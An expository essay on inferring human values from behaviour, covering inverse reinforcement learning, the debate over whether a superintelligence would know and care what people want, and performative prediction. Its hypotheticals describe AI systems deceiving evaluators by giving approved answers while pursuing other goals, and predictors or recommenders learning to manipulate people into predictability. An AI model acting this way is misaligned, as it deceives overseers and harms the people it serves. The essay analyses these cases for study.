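Gorman and Armstrong also assume that anyone who knows both the planner and the policy can work out the values. This is true in the example, because a perverse person who cancels must have wanted to stay. The assumption fails for the indifferent planner, which behaves the same way whatever its owner wants. They admit in a footnote that the assumption does not follow from their formal definitions, but say it excludes only preferences that would never affect anyone's behaviour in any conceivable circumstance.

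The inequality does not close the gap the critics found, because entropy measures an observer's uncertainty over a range of possibilities, while Kolmogorov complexity measures the length of one program. A planner and a reward function can together be the shortest description of a policy, even if they let us answer questions that the policy alone doesn't.

### How people manage it

People work out what others want all the time and often get it right, which ought to be impossible if behaviour fits every set of values. Carla's sister, for example, would know at once that Carla was fed up with the service.

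Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their theorem applies to people too, and conclude that people must share normative assumptions about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational. Carla's sister assumes that people don't enjoy paying for things they never use, and that someone who swears at a menu isn't having fun. Most people would agree, so her inference feels like observation.

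Carla would not settle the matter by saying that she wants to cancel, because speech is behaviour too, and an observer who knows her policy already knows what she would say. On the always-wrong account, her complaint is one more thing she does against her interests. To take her at her word, the observer has to assume that people usually mean what they say about their wishes, and then decide when they don't.

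Gorman and Armstrong describe several kinds of assumption that a machine would need. Some settle conflicts, for example by ranking moral values above matters of taste. Others describe how a person would like to be, perhaps free of unconscious prejudices, or extend old preferences to new situations. They think that writing a complete list by hand would take far too much work. They compare the task to semi-supervised learning, in which a machine gets a few examples with answers and many without. They also suspect that programmers supply such assumptions without noticing, for instance when they correct an "obvious" error or choose a label for their data. Labelling a headline as clickbait, for example, assumes that people click on it without really wanting to.

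Methods for training language models also rely on assumptions of this kind. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the sort of answer they choose. According to *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, this relies on the theory of revealed preference, which AI researchers have mostly adopted from economics without considering alternatives. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that someone who prefers one answer to another may be acting on a deep conviction or a passing whim, may have misunderstood the options, or may be trying to influence how the model turns out. One could assume that everyone has a utility function, a single scale on which they rank outcomes, and estimate it from their choices. The paper objects that this assumption is itself a normative commitment. It is, but such a commitment can be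 reasonable. The theorem shows that some commitment of this kind is necessary, but not which ones are good. Text written by people is also full of judgements about who wanted what and who made a mistake, which is one reason some writers think that language models already know human values.

Looking inside a person's head might reveal values that behaviour doesn't. In an example from an appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, Alice is playing poker with Bob and has a very strong hand. Bob could beat it only with one unlikely pair of cards, but he is betting as if he had them. Alice calls. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. These two reward functions are exact opposites, yet they lead to the same call. But Alice reasons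 from the cards in the first case and from Bob's manner in the second, so an observer who could inspect her reasoning could tell the two cases apart. The observer would first need to know which part of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob, which is itself a hard problem.

### When the planner is known

*Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward function from behaviour. Most methods assume a planner, usually one that is rational or makes random errors. This assumption excludes the degenerate accounts with perverse or indifferent planners, but more than one reward function still fits the behaviour.

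Economists have worked on the same problem separately, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures. They describe a recipe for changing a reward function without changing what a rational person does. Give each situation s any number h(s), and let

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + β × (average h of the next situation) − h(s),

where a is an action and β is the weight that the person gives to next month compared with this month. Whatever the person gains by entering a situation, they lose again on leaving it, so their choices stay the same.

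If a subscriber has β = 0.9, and h is −10 when subscribed and 0 when not, the recipe turns the first column of invented scores into the second.

| | Dislikes subscribing | Enjoys cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| Staying for another month | −1 | 0 |
| Cancelling | −2 | 8 |
| A month without the service | 0 | 0 |

The subscriber in the first column finds the subscription a monthly nuisance and cancelling a chore, while the one in the second doesn't mind the subscription and enjoys cancelling. Both cancel immediately, and both prefer this to waiting a month by exactly 0.8. If the service starts re-enrolling everyone the moment they cancel, the first subscriber stops cancelling, because the chore no longer achieves anything, but the second cancels every month for the pleasure of it. As in Lucas's problem, two reward functions that were indistinguishable under the old rules lead to opposite forecasts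 under the new ones.

Some reward function always fits a person's behaviour perfectly without explaining any of it, even if the person makes random errors. If Carla cancels with a probability of 0.8, a reward of log 0.8 for cancelling and log 0.2 for staying will reproduce her behaviour exactly. This closely resembles the always-right account. Rawat and Rust point out that such a reward function generally differs from the true one.

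*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states that behaviour identifies rewards only up to changes of the kind above, however rich the data. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to very general sets of situations and actions, and adds that rewards for things the person never does are also undetermined. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts from a formula that covers all the reward functions that produce a given policy, then chooses among them by preferring certain simple structures. With the planner fixed, the set of candidates is much smaller than in Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, but the preference for simplicity is still an assumption that the behaviour can't confirm.

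Further assumptions can remove most of the ambiguity. One is that the observer already knows the reward for one action in each situation. If the observer knew that cancelling scored −2, only the first column of the table would fit. Rawat and Rust warn that this assumption is "far from innocuous", because a wrong value still fits the behaviour perfectly but produces wrong rewards and possibly wrong forecasts. The observer can also watch the same person under different rules. Haoyang Cao and colleagues proved in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify the rewards up to a constant. Automatic re-enrolment would be such a test, since the two subscribers respond to it differently.

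But watching people in more environments helps only if the observer knows the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer knows what Carla would do in every environment, and the five accounts of her still fit.

These methods can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe a Google project that used 110 million trips to estimate which routes travellers prefer, and improved the quality of its recommended routes by 16–24%. We can fairly safely assume that travellers are trying to get somewhere by a route they like. We can be less confident about what someone wants when they pay every month for films they don't watch.

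Behaviour may also not reveal what a person or machine believes, even when the observer knows the objective. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) imagine a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each one works in its usual patients. They ask what it would choose for patients whose blood pressure is held fixed by a second drug. Two internal models of the disease fit everything the AI has seen and done, but the better treatment for these new patients is different under each model. An observer can sometimes rule out a choice, especially if that blood pressure was already common among the earlier patients. But Bellot and colleagues prove that behaviour alone can't reveal how harmful or fair the AI believes its decisions to be. Their proofs assume that the AI acts optimally on its beliefs, which people often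 don't do.

### Right and wrong models of human error

Inference depends on an assumed planner, so it matters a great deal what happens if the assumption is slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly which errors the standard models tolerate. They think no realistic model of human behaviour will ever be completely right, except possibly in very narrow domains. Their *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) extends the analysis to people who give extra weight to the immediate present, as psychologists find most people do.

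Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an irrational person's preferences can be easier to infer than a rational person's, provided the observer has the right model of the irrationality. A perfectly rational person always takes the better option, however small the difference, so the choice doesn't show how strongly they prefer it. Someone who makes random errors might take a slightly better option 60% of the time and a much better one 95%, and these frequencies reveal the strength of the preference. Chan, Critch and Dragan proved that in some cases the rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about the reward function while the error-prone person's reveals all of it.

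They also simulated drivers with four possible reward functions. The drivers who planned furthest ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function, so their driving removed almost none of the observer's uncertainty about which one they had. The most short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and their driving removed about half of that uncertainty.

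This shows that irrationality does not by itself hide values. It is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, because the observer in these simulations is given the right model of the driver, whereas the theorem concerns an observer who has to find one. Chan and colleagues found that wrongly modelling a systematically biased person as someone who merely makes random errors could be worse than making no inference at all. Assuming the right kind of bias with the wrong strength usually did much better, which suggests that a rough model of human error may be good enough for some purposes.

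Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody can look up a real person's reward function. Researchers could ask real people for their values and test whether an algorithm recovers them from behaviour, but they would first have to decide which answers to believe. That decision would require a normative assumption, which the method was meant to replace.

Another approach is to learn from labelled examples. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on behaviour paired with known reward functions, and the model learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, without an explicit theory of human error. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards even from very poor demonstrations about as accurately as those demonstrations allowed. This is consistent with the theorem, because the labels supply information that is missing from the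 behaviour. The method also requires that new behaviour come from the same distribution as the training examples. A programmer can write down the goal for a robot arm, but to use the method on subscribers, the streaming service would need thousands of customers whose real wishes it already knew. Someone would also have to decide whether Ben, who forgot that he was paying, counts as wanting to stay.

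### Telling help from manipulation

The same ambiguity affects the word "manipulation". Armstrong and Mindermann mention a system that shows people manipulative advertisements, sees them buy the products, and naively concludes that the people like the products. They propose a definition under which a system overrides someone's reward function if it puts them in a situation where their own policy leads to high regret, as measured by that function. By this definition, burying the button overrides Carla's wishes if she is frustrated, but does her no harm if she is always right. If the reversed account is true, showing her the button overrides her wishes.

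They acknowledge that the definition has awkward consequences. A system that merely fails to make a person perfectly rational also counts as overriding them, and a system that took over an irrational person's decisions might raise that person's score. Their formalism has no term for a person's interest in deciding for themselves. But it does show why a company can't use a behaviour predictor to check whether the company is manipulating people. The predictor can forecast perfectly that Carla will stay if the button is hard to find, but the forecast is consistent with every account of whether this is good for her.

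## The dispute over whether a dangerous AI would know what people want

The people who have argued most about the reassurance, on both sides, assume that a sufficiently clever machine would work out what people want much as Carla's sister does, from what they say and from general knowledge of human life. They rarely worry about the ambiguity in Carla's behaviour, and disagree instead about what such a machine would do with its knowledge of what people want.

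### Loosemore's argument

Many stories about dangerous AI describe a machine that carries out a kind instruction in a horrible way. In one, the machine puts people on the dopamine drip that Pinker objected to. In another, a *superintelligence*, an AI far cleverer than any person, rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. The AI researcher Richard Loosemore argued in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) that these stories contradict themselves, because the machine is too clever for anyone to outwit yet holds an opinion that would make us doubt a person's sanity. Bill Hibbard had made a similar objection in 2006 to a story by the AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, in which an AI trained to value smiling faces fills the galaxy with tiny pictures of them. Hibbard pointed out that this AI can control a galaxy but can't tell a picture of a smile from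 a human face.

In *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses*, Kaj Sotala illustrates the argument with a series of tests. A programmer asks an AI to put a red block on a green one, turn off the lights and write a sonnet. The programmer then asks whether "a spring day" would work as well as "a summer's day" in the first line, and the AI answers that it wouldn't scan. To pass these tests, the AI must understand a great deal about what the programmer intends. Loosemore thinks an AI capable of mistaking a dopamine drip for happiness would have gone wrong much earlier, perhaps by writing a sonnet when the programmer asked it to move a block.

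The argument has six steps:

1. An AI that could overpower people would have to interpret ambiguous words and situations correctly, using a great deal of context.
2. "Make people happy" is ambiguous in the ordinary way, and the context, including people's protests, makes it plain that nobody means a drip.
3. An AI that receives this instruction acts on what it takes the instruction to mean.
4. An AI that put people on drips would therefore have misread the instruction very badly.
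5. An AI that misread one instruction so badly would misread others too, and would have failed much easier tests.
6. Such an AI would therefore be too incompetent to threaten anyone.

To support the fifth step, Loosemore argues that the stories rely on what he calls the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, which means that once the machine has reached a conclusion, it never considers that its reasoning may be wrong. He argues that a superintelligence would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be wrong and that it sometimes has to cut a calculation short. If its own programmers were begging it not to install the drips, it would have strong evidence of an error.

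Loosemore blames an old picture of AI as a machine that reasons in explicit logical statements. His alternative is a system that reaches an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once, as he thinks brains do. He counted about seven billion working examples of the second kind, all human, and none of the first. Today's language models are neural networks, which are closer to his alternative, and they do interpret instructions in context. He was right to doubt that advanced AI would take instructions too literally.

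Loosemore used a comparison to answer the suspicion that he wins by definition, simply by deciding that no *true* superintelligence would install the dopamine drips. If someone reports that a sea slug bit off a swimmer's leg, we can object that sea slugs have soft mouths and are far too small. That objection relies on facts about sea slugs, not on how we define "slug". His answer is fair, provided that choosing the drip really is a failure of intelligence.

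### The genie that knows but doesn't care

Rob Bensinger had denied this in 2013, in response to an earlier version of Loosemore's argument. He later joined the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group co-founded by Yudkowsky that warns of the dangers of superintelligence. People usually sum up his reply in the slogan that the genie knows but doesn't care. In his story, someone summons a superintelligence, wishes for their values to be fulfilled and ends up in a heap of ashes. The superintelligence understood what the person meant, had the power to grant the wish and bore no grudge, but it had a different objective.

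This denies the third step. If an AI's objective is a score that its programmers wrote down, the AI does whatever raises the score. It may know that people hate the drip and that its programmers meant something different. Choosing the drip would then not show that it had misread them, and we could infer nothing about its competence elsewhere. Similarly, the streaming service's optimiser could accurately record Carla's wish to leave and still hide the cancel button, because its objective is to keep her paying.

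Programmers might hope to get round this by telling the system to adopt better goals once it is clever enough to understand them. Bensinger answered that they would have to build this instruction into an early, crude version that doesn't yet understand it, so they would have to rely on rough indicators of good behaviour. If one of these was wrong, the later, cleverer system would recognise the mistake but have no reason to correct it. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, compared this to the way people learn that evolution "designed" sex for reproduction and still use contraception.

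Critics replied that Bensinger had assumed a particular design, in which the goal is written separately from the system's understanding of language. They considered instead a system whose only goals are to understand English and to follow the instruction to be friendly. Its idea of friendliness would become more detailed as its English improved, and its programmers could test that idea along the way without writing out a list of human values. Loosemore added that checking plans against what people had asked for would be part of the goal itself, so the system would have no motive to evade the check.

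Later techniques give this objection some support. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, for example, a language model judges whether answers follow written principles, and those judgements help train the model. Bensinger said in 2023 that parts of his essay were wrong or confusing, and singled out the idea that programmers could give an AI a complete, hand-written objective.

But the objection doesn't show that the third step holds for every AI. It describes a design in which an AI's understanding governs its actions, and someone has to build that design and make sure it works. Fluent conversation is poor evidence that it does. A reader's comment on *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* describes a system that has mastered language but whose objective is to raise people's dopamine. If an interviewer asks whether dopamine drips are a good idea, the system says no, because it correctly predicts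 that this answer will raise the interviewer's dopamine most. Such a system would pass all the tests with the blocks and the sonnet.

### Indifference and difficulty

Sotala had worked with MIRI and came to think that it had treated two claims as one. The *Indifference Thesis* is that an AI with no hostile goals can still be dangerous because it doesn't care about some of the things that people care about, just as builders pave over ants' nests without hating ants. The *Difficulty Thesis* is that getting an AI to care about human values in the right way is very hard, even for people who take every precaution. Sotala accepts the first and thinks that stories about drips illustrate it well enough, but that they don't support the second. An AI that took instructions so literally would have failed its tests long before, and nobody can install a one-sentence goal in an AI.

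Even if true, the claim that a dangerous AI would know what people want would not refute the Indifference Thesis. A builder who was the world's leading expert on ants could still pave over their nest. The claim could refute the part of the Difficulty Thesis about an AI struggling to learn what people value, but not the part about getting it to care.

Sotala defends only a weaker version, that human values are harder to learn and internalise than most other concepts. One reason is that an AI might agree with people about familiar cases but extend the same values in ways they would reject. He repeats a reader's example. Human attitudes to eating meat change slowly, partly because people enjoy it. An AI wouldn't share that enjoyment, so it might start from ordinary human views and quickly come to treat a cow's life as equal to a person's.

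The same reader who imagined the dopamine system argued that training could go wrong in a simpler way. If mind-altering drugs never came up in the training examples, "raise dopamine" might fit those examples as well as human values do. Sotala replied that hardly anyone considers dopamine drips in childhood either, yet most people reject the idea as soon as they hear it. A system that learns the ordinary cases properly may have to learn so much of the underlying structure that it also judges the strange ones correctly. This is a good reply unless people have a source of guidance that the machine lacks, and Sotala thinks emotional empathy might be one.

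### The argument over GPT-4

In 2023, the two sides began to argue about a concrete case, GPT-4. Barnett argued that writers at MIRI had expected difficulty both in making an AI care about human values and in *specifying* those values, that is, producing a function that scores outcomes roughly as an ordinary person would. In one of Yudkowsky's stories, someone wishes for their mother to be farther from the centre of a burning building but forgets to ask that she arrive unharmed. In a talk, Soares used the scene from *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room.

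GPT-4 generally did what people meant in cases like these, and gave sensible answers when they asked whether an outcome was good. Barnett concluded that GPT-4 was on the way to solving the specification problem about as well as humans do, and that MIRI should become more optimistic. He did not argue that it was easy to solve alignment, the wider problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their designers intend.

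Yudkowsky answered that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because someone has to get all of it into an AI's preferences, which is much harder than getting it into the AI's predictions. He compared progress on prediction to making better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might need good bearings but was never held up by the lack of them.

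Bensinger explained why preferences should be harder to get right than beliefs. Reality "bites back" against false beliefs, he argued, because a system that reasons badly about biochemistry will make errors that its trainers can see. A system with bad goals may predict just as well as one with good goals. A critic objected that trainers can penalise bad behaviour as easily as bad predictions, since they choose what to score. Bensinger replied with the example of an AI whose trainers want it to make as much diamond as possible. If the AI wants to calculate digits of pi, but believes that making diamonds will help it do so, it earns the same score as an AI that wants diamonds. As in the theorem about planners and rewards, the same behaviour fits different goals, though here the behaviour is the AI's rather than Carla's.

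Soares thought the hard part of specification had always been finding goals that stay good when an extremely powerful system pursues them to the limit. In his view, answers to everyday dilemmas, such as calling an ambulance when a woman is in labour and the car has a flat tyre, don't contain the information needed to find such goals. Barnett asked him to name something that people could do and the next models could not. Soares proposed training a model only on texts from before 1990 and asking it what superintelligent machines should aim for. He doubted that it would think of the indirect answers that researchers have since suggested, such as giving the machines a pointer to human wishes instead of a list. He admitted that this experiment would test the relevant ability only tangentially.

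Another participant noticed that the two sides meant different things by "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say when asked, which anyone can report. Yudkowsky and his colleagues meant what people would conclude after long and careful reflection, including on arguments that nobody has yet thought of. Yudkowsky calls this ideal *coherent extrapolated volition*. Working it out would take original moral thinking, which this participant thought far beyond GPT-4. The two kinds of values can differ within one person, as they do for the reluctant smoker.

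Barnett replied that Yudkowsky himself had recommended starting with AI systems that perform limited tasks, such as curing cancer without killing the patients. He argued that these systems need a much less complete account of human values, and that GPT-4 was real progress towards it. That seems right, and it is compatible with most of what Yudkowsky said, because Barnett was describing an understanding of values that a system can use, while Yudkowsky was describing one that motivates it. Good answers from GPT-4 are weak evidence that it has the motivating kind.

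### How well recent models judge

Barnett's claim about ordinary judgement has held up well. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) paired 37 kinds of behaviour with 15 settings to produce 555 cases, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. A group of 555 Americans each rated the appropriateness of 50 cases on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's. Later in 2025, GPT-5 did better than 97.8% of participants.

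The comparison favours the models, because they had to guess the average while the participants gave their own opinions. The models also shared some odd mistakes. GPT-4.5 rated the acceptability of waving to a friend in one's own room at about 3, whereas people rated it at nearly 8. Strimling and colleagues distinguish between extracting a consensus from text and understanding it as a person does.

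Moral dilemmas are a harder test, and the results depend on what researchers ask for. MoReBench is a collection of dilemmas with rubrics, written by philosophers, that list the points a good analysis should cover. Three leading models scored between 68% and 72% when they wrote free-form analyses of 100 of these cases. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, thought this unfair because nobody puts every relevant consideration into one essay. They asked the models to write rubrics instead, as the philosophers had, and the models' rubrics captured 83.6% to 89.0% of what the philosophers had included. They also found that 44% of the human rubrics broke the benchmark's requirement of generality. Rewriting those rubrics raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points.

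Four much smaller models scored almost as well at writing rubrics (81.2% to 86.2%), although their free analyses scored below 60%. Zhu and Lazar take this to show that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. The high rubric scores could also mean that the test is too easy, because a long enough list will include most of what anyone would think of. Listing considerations is also easier than weighing them, as Zhu and Lazar accept.

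Models' judgements are less steady than these figures suggest. Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 experiment in which irrelevant emotional details shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that models agree well with people in some languages and poorly in others, and that their judgements shift when a prompt gives them a persona or frames the case differently. These inconsistencies suggest that models may not have a firm grasp of right and wrong.

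Even so, the first two steps of Loosemore's argument look sound for systems of this kind. Models that can follow complicated instructions can also recognise that nobody wants to spend their life on a drip. But these studies test judgement only when the models are asked for it, so they do not show what governs the models' actions.

### A concept that someone has to find

In 2020, the alignment researcher John Wentworth suggested that learning to predict might also achieve most of what is needed to give an AI good goals, an idea he called "Alignment By Default". A system trained to predict a huge amount of data about a world full of people can't track every molecule, so it needs concepts that summarise a lot of detail and stay useful across situations, as the concept of a tree does. If human values are a summary of this kind, a good predictor will probably form an internal concept of them without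 being specifically trained to.

This argument resembles Dennett's case for beliefs and desires, and both hold only for a predictor that has limited computing power and must predict a wide range of human behaviour.

The designers would still have to locate the concept and make it the system's objective. They might label some outcomes as good and others as bad, and hope that further training connects the objective to the existing concept. That should take far fewer examples than teaching human values from nothing. But people make mistakes when labelling. A good predictor will also have an accurate concept of what the labellers are likely to approve of, which fits the labels better than human values do because it fits the mistakes too. One participant in the argument over GPT-4 made the related point that improving a system's picture of the world makes all the wrong goals easier to pick out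 as well as the right one.

The concept may also change after the designers have found it. Soares gives the example of an AI meant to make diamonds, whose programmers have marked the carbon atoms in its model of the world. The AI then learns nuclear physics and replaces the atoms in its model with protons, neutrons and electrons. Its predictions improve, but the mark no longer refers to anything, and the AI loses track of its objective. An objective attached to a system's early concept of human wishes could fail in the same way when the system learns more about people.

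### General systems and narrow ones

Loosemore, Bensinger, Yudkowsky, Barnett and Wentworth could all agree that a sufficiently general AI would know a great deal about what people value. Bensinger's reply depends on this, since the genie in it knows what people want. They would still disagree about how hard it is to turn that knowledge into an objective.

None of them has to make any claim about a narrow predictor. Loosemore's first step concerns an AI that can outwit humanity in every kind of situation, which takes the same skill in interpretation that would tell it what "happy" means. The streaming service's model couldn't move a block or write a sonnet, but nobody would call it incompetent for that, because its job involves neither. Its inability to tell what Carla wants isn't a sign of incompetence either, since it wouldn't have made the model fail any earlier test.

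## How a predictor without knowledge of values can cause harm

A model that forecasts only cancellations can't hurt Carla by itself. It can once the company connects it to an optimiser. Let x be the company's record of a subscriber, a an action the company could take, and b the behaviour it is after, here staying for another month. The predictor supplies P(b | a, x), the probability of that behaviour if the company takes that action. The optimiser then picks

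a* = the action a with the highest P(b | a, x).

No term in this formula represents what the subscriber wants. The record x may contain signs of this, such as Carla's two visits to the help pages, but they affect the choice only if they change the forecast.

### Eight hundred people who wanted to leave

Suppose the service has 10,000 subscribers, and 1,200 of them want to leave. It has tested three designs of its cancellation page, and its model correctly predicts how many people will cancel under each. Assume for now that nobody cancels by mistake.

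| Design | Predicted cancellations | Subscribers who stay | Held against their wish |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-click button | 12% | 8,800 | 0 |
| Button inside a menu | 9% | 9,100 | 300 |
| Button inside a menu, then a phone call | 4% | 9,600 | 800 |

The optimiser picks the third design, which keeps 800 people who want to leave. They each pay $10 a month, so this design brings in $8,000 a month that the first would have lost. The harm doesn't come from a forecasting error. A less accurate predictor might have ranked the designs wrongly, leading the optimiser to pick one that let more people leave.

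The company's database has no equivalent of the last column. Suppose instead that only 400 people want to leave, and that the one-click button is so close to the play button that another 800 cancel by accident. The model would make the same three forecasts and the optimiser would choose the same page, but that page would now be the best one for subscribers. Whether the system harms or protects subscribers therefore depends on how many of them want to leave, which its calculations don't include.

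The company could change the objective to count one point for each subscriber who stays and subtract a penalty λ for each one it keeps against their wishes. The designs would then score 8,800, 9,100 − 300λ and 9,600 − 800λ. The one-click button scores highest only if λ is greater than 1, which means the company considers it worse to keep an unwilling subscriber than to lose one. The company would also have to estimate how many unwilling subscribers each design keeps. It could interview a sample of them, but that requires the normative assumption that people usually mean what they say about wanting to leave.

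### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast can also do harm when nobody is trying to bring about the behaviour it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. In the paper's example, a bank expects an applicant to default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

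The usual theory of machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a function D(θ), where θ stands for the numbers that define the model and D(θ) for the data that appear once people act on its forecasts. They measure a model by its *performative risk*,

PR(θ) = the average error of model θ on data from D(θ).

Because θ appears twice, a model can lower its error either by describing people better or by changing them to fit its description. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes its aim as finding algorithms that produce models that work well on the data those models bring about.

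Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the forecast, and the same formulas can describe the bank. Suppose that it sorts its borrowers into two equally large groups, a riskier one (X = 1) and a safer one (X = −1). It forecasts that a borrower will miss a payment with probability ½ + θX, and charges more interest when the forecast is higher. The true probability is

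½ + μX + εθX,

where μ is how far each group's risk would lie from one half if the forecasts had no effect, and ε is the strength of the forecast's effect on borrowers. Let both be 0.2. If the bank charged everyone the same rate, 70% of the riskier group would miss a payment. The bank trains its first model on data from that time, then retrains it on the results of each round.

| Model | Forecast for the riskier group | Share who then miss a payment |
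|---|---|---|
| First | 70% | 74% |
| Second | 74% | 74.8% |
| Third | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Eventually | 75% | 75% |

Perdomo and colleagues call the model in the last row *performatively stable*, because retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model again. The stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε), which is 0.25 here. An auditor comparing the forecasts with the outcomes would find a perfect match. But five in every hundred borrowers in the riskier group miss a payment only because of the rate that the forecast led the bank to charge. In the safer group, the same process reduces missed payments from 30% to 25%, so the total doesn't change.

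Retraining doesn't always settle down like this. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the measure of error has a suitable shape and a small change in the model has only a small effect on people. Many institutions break the second condition by using cut-offs, for example when a school gives extra help to every pupil whose forecast falls below a certain number. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that forecasters don't need this condition when their forecasts affect only the outcome. They can always find predictions that match what happens on average, even if people react against them. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible because people react to them.

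A forecast can match the average and still be almost useless. In Perdomo's example, an event happens one percentage point more often than forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point less often if it is higher. A forecaster who alternates between 50% and slightly more is right on average, but does no better than someone guessing a coin toss. Forecasts of 0% and 100% would each be right 99 times in 100. They are equally accurate, but if the event is a family losing its home, the family would strongly prefer the forecast of 0%.

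### Why accuracy can hide the damage

A similar problem affects the hypothetical hospital that rations radiotherapy by forecast survival. Suppose, using invented numbers, that when the hospital treated everyone, 40% of patients with fast-growing tumours and 60% of those with slow-growing ones survived for six months. The hospital then stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, and their six-month survival falls to 20%. The gap between the groups has doubled from 20 to 40 percentage points, so the model separates short survivors from long ones better than before.

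Another standard check, calibration, would reveal the problem at first. A model is *calibrated* if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance of survival, 40% survive. Here only 20% do. But many hospitals would respond by retraining the model, as much of the medical literature advises. The new model would forecast 20%, the hospital would keep withholding treatment, and 20% would survive, so the model would pass the check while the harm continued.

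Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model which is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it can't have improved treatment. Either the hospital treats everyone as it did before, or it has changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. A helpful model may even seem to get worse. If doctors give drugs to patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack, fewer of those patients have one, and the predictions look too high. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving the model to a random selection of doctors and comparing how their patients fare with the patients of other doctors. This measures patients' outcomes instead of the predictions' accuracy. It still relies on the assumption that patients want to survive, which few people would dispute.

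*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes another way that using a forecast can keep its errors from being corrected. Some patients with failing lungs need a machine that adds oxygen to their blood outside the body. The treatment is expensive and often causes complications, so a hospital might refuse it to anyone whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%. If this rule excludes patients who have had stem-cell transplants, even fewer of them may survive. The machine may later improve enough to save many of them, but the hospital wouldn't find out because none of them would receive it.

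### Do click-maximising systems make people more predictable?

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that social-media algorithms which maximise clicks will "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour". He adds that this may be contributing to polarisation, but the only support he gives for the claim in that paper is a magazine article he co-wrote.

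Clicks and predictability are different objectives. If a reader clicks on half of all left-wing articles and half of all right-wing ones, the system gets a click half the time whatever it shows. If the reader becomes a partisan who clicks on 90% of one kind and 10% of the other, the system can show only the first kind and get a click 90% of the time, although the reader's average interest in the two kinds is still 50%. Predictability increases clicks here because it lets the system choose articles the reader is likely to click on. But a reader who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and gives the system no clicks. A system scored on forecast accuracy would gain whether the reader became a partisan or stopped clicking altogether.

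Even if a system could improve its score by changing people, it may not learn to do it. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's score, *revealed* if the training method would teach that behaviour given enough capacity and experience, and *pursued* if the system ends up doing it. An incentive that is present but not revealed is *hidden*.

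The bank shows how training can hide an incentive. Each time it retrains, it looks for the best model of the latest data and treats those data as given. It never asks how a different model would have changed the borrowers, so it ends up forecasting 75%. A procedure that scored each model on the data which that model brings about would instead choose

θ = μ/(1 − 2ε) = ⅓.

The predictor would forecast that 83% of the riskier group will miss a payment, when about 77% would. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's (0.183 compared with 0.188), because the exaggerated forecasts push borrowers closer to certain failure or certain success. That makes borrowers easier to predict, which more than offsets the error added by exaggerating. The procedure doesn't need to represent what borrowers want, or even that they are people.

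Krueger and colleagues built a simple test of the same problem. A model has to predict two random numbers, both zero on average, so guessing zero for each minimises its immediate error. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes less variable at the next step and therefore easier to predict. Models given ordinary training passed the test by guessing zero. They often failed when the researchers added an outer loop that trained several models side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies from the best fifth. Each model still learned only from its present error, but the outer loop favoured models whose earlier guesses had made their later task easier.

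A company could create such a loop without noticing. Suppose it runs five versions of its recommender for a month, keeps the one with the best metrics, and repeats the process with new versions of that one. If one version happens to make its users more predictable, and this improves the metrics, the company will tend to keep it, even if the engineers never thought about changing anyone's interests.

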